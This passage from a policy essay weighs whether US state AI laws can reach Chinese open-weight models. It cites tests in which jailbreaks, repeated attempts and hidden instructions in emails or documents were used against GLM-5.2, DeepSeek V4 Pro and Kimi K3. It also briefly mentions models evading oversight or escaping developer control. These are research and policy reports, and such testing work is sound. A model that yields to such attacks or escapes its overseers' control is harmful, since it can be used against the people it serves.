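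But the lag may be short. The security company Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a test of long cyberattacks on which every publicly evaluated model scored zero at the end of 2025. Closed models began to solve parts of it in early 2026, and K3 did so a few months later. Irregular thinks the closed models' remaining advantage is mostly their reliability over a long attack.

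The objection is right that Chinese open models are close, if a gap of four to eight months counts as close. They were further behind on the hardest hacking tasks in July, and the public evidence about weapons is more limited. CAISI's biology test checks whether a model answers sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers are correct.

### How well do their safeguards work?

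GLM-5.2 refused most of the thirty openly malicious hacking requests CAISI sent it, even when the testers used the most effective of thirty public jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's refusals). But it never refused to help with ten exploit-building tasks that had no openly malicious purpose. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did. In another test, none of 31 public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2 by hiding instructions in emails, documents or calendar entries.

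Other Chinese models were easier to misuse. AISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but a few more attempts usually got past the refusal. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or network attacks in the joint test.

Better refusals would help only up to a point, because people who run an open model themselves can remove its refusals, whether the model is American or foreign. Open models can also be much cheaper to misuse. AISI estimated that one long attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although V4 Pro didn't get as far.

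### Replies to the objection

**Disclosure gives the public evidence about the leading models.** Singer and Phillips-Robins call SB 53's measures "evidence-generating". A large developer must explain how it tests for catastrophic risk and whether outside evaluators took part. It must also address the risk that a model used inside the company will get around its oversight. Since open models follow a few months later, hospitals and software companies can also learn from a good report about an American model what attackers may soon be able to do without safeguards.

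The weakness of this reply is that developers write the reports themselves. The California legislature removed a requirement for outside audits before passing the law, and companies can redact trade secrets and security details. A report about Claude also doesn't cover Kimi K3's safeguards. Government testing can fill some of that gap. CAISI, for example, ran GLM-5.2 on its own cloud servers without asking Z.ai for access.

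**The most dangerous new abilities may appear first at companies the laws can reach.** AISI has consistently found that the most capable models are closed, and in April 2026 it recorded some of its largest jumps in hacking ability with Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Defenders can use the months before open models catch up to fix vulnerable software. But large developers send California summaries about internal use only once a quarter, so a gap of four to seven months leaves time for just one or two. The summaries can serve as a warning only if officials act on them quickly, and they would no longer do so if a Chinese laboratory took the lead.

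The laws can also reduce the risk of accidents inside American companies, such as an unreleased model escaping its developer's control. Criminals can switch to Chinese models, but that would not undo a reduction in these accidents. The laws would do very little about similar accidents in China. Suppose, using invented figures, that misuse accounts for half of all catastrophic risk and accidents inside American companies for a quarter. Even if every criminal switched to Chinese models and the laws did nothing about misuse, reducing those accidents by a fifth would lower the total risk by 5%.

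**Foreign companies that want customers may comply.** Chinese developers, for example, have a commercial reason to do so because there is European demand for their models. DeepSeek has published a training summary for V4, and Z.ai delayed the open release of GLM-5.3 for safety reasons. According to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a researcher at Concordia AI said this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as a reason for delaying an open release.

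It is hard to attribute Z.ai's delay to the three laws, because the company may have had its own reasons or been responding to the Chinese government. The commercial incentive also has little effect in California and New York while Chinese developers remain below the size thresholds. Z.ai's revenue was $105 million in 2025 and, according to CAISI, has doubled every year since 2022. At that pace, it would pass $500 million in 2028, and Z.ai could become a large frontier developer in 2029. A company that wants downloads rather than paying customers has much less reason to comply, whatever its size.

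The replies justify keeping the laws because the laws reveal information about the leading companies. But the replies don't show that the laws protect anyone from a criminal with a downloaded model, and that protection has to come from other measures.

### Measures that act elsewhere

Governments could avoid needing authority over foreign developers by regulating American companies, controlling the supply of chips or doing their own testing.

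The narrowest option is to ban government bodies from using Chinese models. The Senate defence bill would apply such a ban to the Department of Defense, but it was still a proposal in October. A ban would protect sensitive systems from faulty or manipulated models, but it would not stop criminals from using the models. Contractors would have to trace where their software came from, and Just Security points out that code written at a start-up may later end up with a defence contractor.

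The federal government could go further by using the Commerce Department's rules on information and communications technology and services (ICTS), which let it restrict technology from foreign adversaries. Just Security argues that these rules could bar American companies from hosting Chinese models or sending traffic to Chinese APIs. There are two precedents:

- In June 2024 the department banned the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software because Russian law could force the company to help the intelligence services.
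- In January 2025 it restricted a whole category of technology for internet-connected vehicles if the supplier was subject to Chinese or Russian control.

The department does not appear to have used these rules against a Chinese language model. If it did, it could enforce them against Amazon or Microsoft without authority over Moonshot. American businesses would lose some of their cheapest models, but anyone could still download the weights or use a host abroad. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposes such limits and argues that "open-source models that are excellent should be used."

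A rule against distributing the weights themselves would also face a constitutional challenge. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether weights are speech and recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system.

Chip controls apply before a developer trains a model. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, has said that Moonshot obtained advanced American chips directly and through Thailand, and that it trained K3 partly on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable 5. Two bills pending in August, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act, would tighten the chip rules, and the Treasury Secretary has threatened sanctions over this kind of copying. Tighter controls could delay the next model, but they would reduce American chip companies' sales and encourage China to replace their chips. Huxiu reports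 that DeepSeek trained V4 entirely on Huawei chips. Z.ai produced GLM-5.2 despite being on the Commerce Department's Entity List. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after a developer publishes weights, but only at the right chokepoints.

Lawmakers could also require hosts and business users to test models. None of the three laws requires companies to test models merely because they host them. Just Security found only one case of a major cloud provider publicly claiming to have tested a specific Chinese model, which was Microsoft's claim about DeepSeek-R1. Microsoft now says in its documentation that models it doesn't sell directly "have not been evaluated by Microsoft" and leaves testing to customers.

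A duty to test would protect ordinary customers, particularly from models that are easy to hijack. A bank could then choose a host partly on its test results. But large hosts could afford the testing more easily than small ones, and some users might avoid the testing by running the weights themselves. The duty would work best for companies that give a model access to email or customer accounts, where a hijacked model can do more damage.

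Public testing is probably the best value of these measures. Just Security estimates that $60 million a year would let CAISI evaluate Chinese models regularly, along with its other work. That is less than half the cost of training one model at the states' threshold. By August, CAISI had published five reports on Chinese open models since January 2025, but no law requires testing before release, and a test can only warn people about a model. Warnings can also come late. The joint K3 results came out only four days before Moonshot planned to release the weights, and according to Just Security, the Commerce Department held back CAISI's results on DeepSeek-R1 for months.

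An agreement between governments could cover the developers that the three laws cannot reach. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the United States and China set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for communicating about incidents in September 2026. They have also agreed to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons. None of these arrangements appears to require a laboratory to test a model or publish a report before releasing its weights. A binding agreement could require Chinese and American laboratories to run the same tests, but it would take years to negotiate, and each government would need a way to check the other's laboratories.

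### Has China limited the export of weights?

China has proposed export controls on some AI technology but has not banned the release of open weights. On 16 October 2026, its commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports. Some coverage, including *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (Chan, 2026), made the controls sound as if they were already in force. The public could comment until 15 November, and the ministries do not appear to have published the final list by early December.

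The draft would prohibit the export of AI technology for generating and altering malicious code, and would restrict the export of technology that uses AI to find software vulnerabilities. But Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026) reports that companies would get automatic licences to release AI technology as open source, and that technology already in the public domain would be exempt. Customers abroad could also keep using restricted models through APIs and apps, though installing a restricted model on computers abroad would count as an export.

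Companies already have to register with China's commerce ministry before they export any of the listed technologies, and must do so until the final list takes effect, according to the ministry in ifeng's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax completed the registration for open releases and overseas licensing within about a week. MiniMax's registration covers some models it has not yet released, according to Yicai's *MINIMAX：完成若干近期已发布及预期将发布的模型的开源及海外授权使用所需的商务部技术出口登记手续* (2026). Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, after the requirement began.

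Beijing could still tighten the rules. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, August 2026) argued that the government wanted both openness and control and had not decided how to balance them. *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026) interprets the October draft as a sign that Beijing can stop open-weight releases if it chooses.

If the automatic licences stay in the final list, little will change for California, New York or the EU, although China's commerce ministry will know more about coming releases than they do. If Beijing withdrew the licences, regulators in all three places would gain some leverage. Moonshot could still sell access to its next model from its own computers, so it would have customers in Europe and California and could shut the service down if a regulator ordered it to. That model also could not qualify for the EU's open-source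 exemption. But European companies could no longer run new Chinese models on their own machines.
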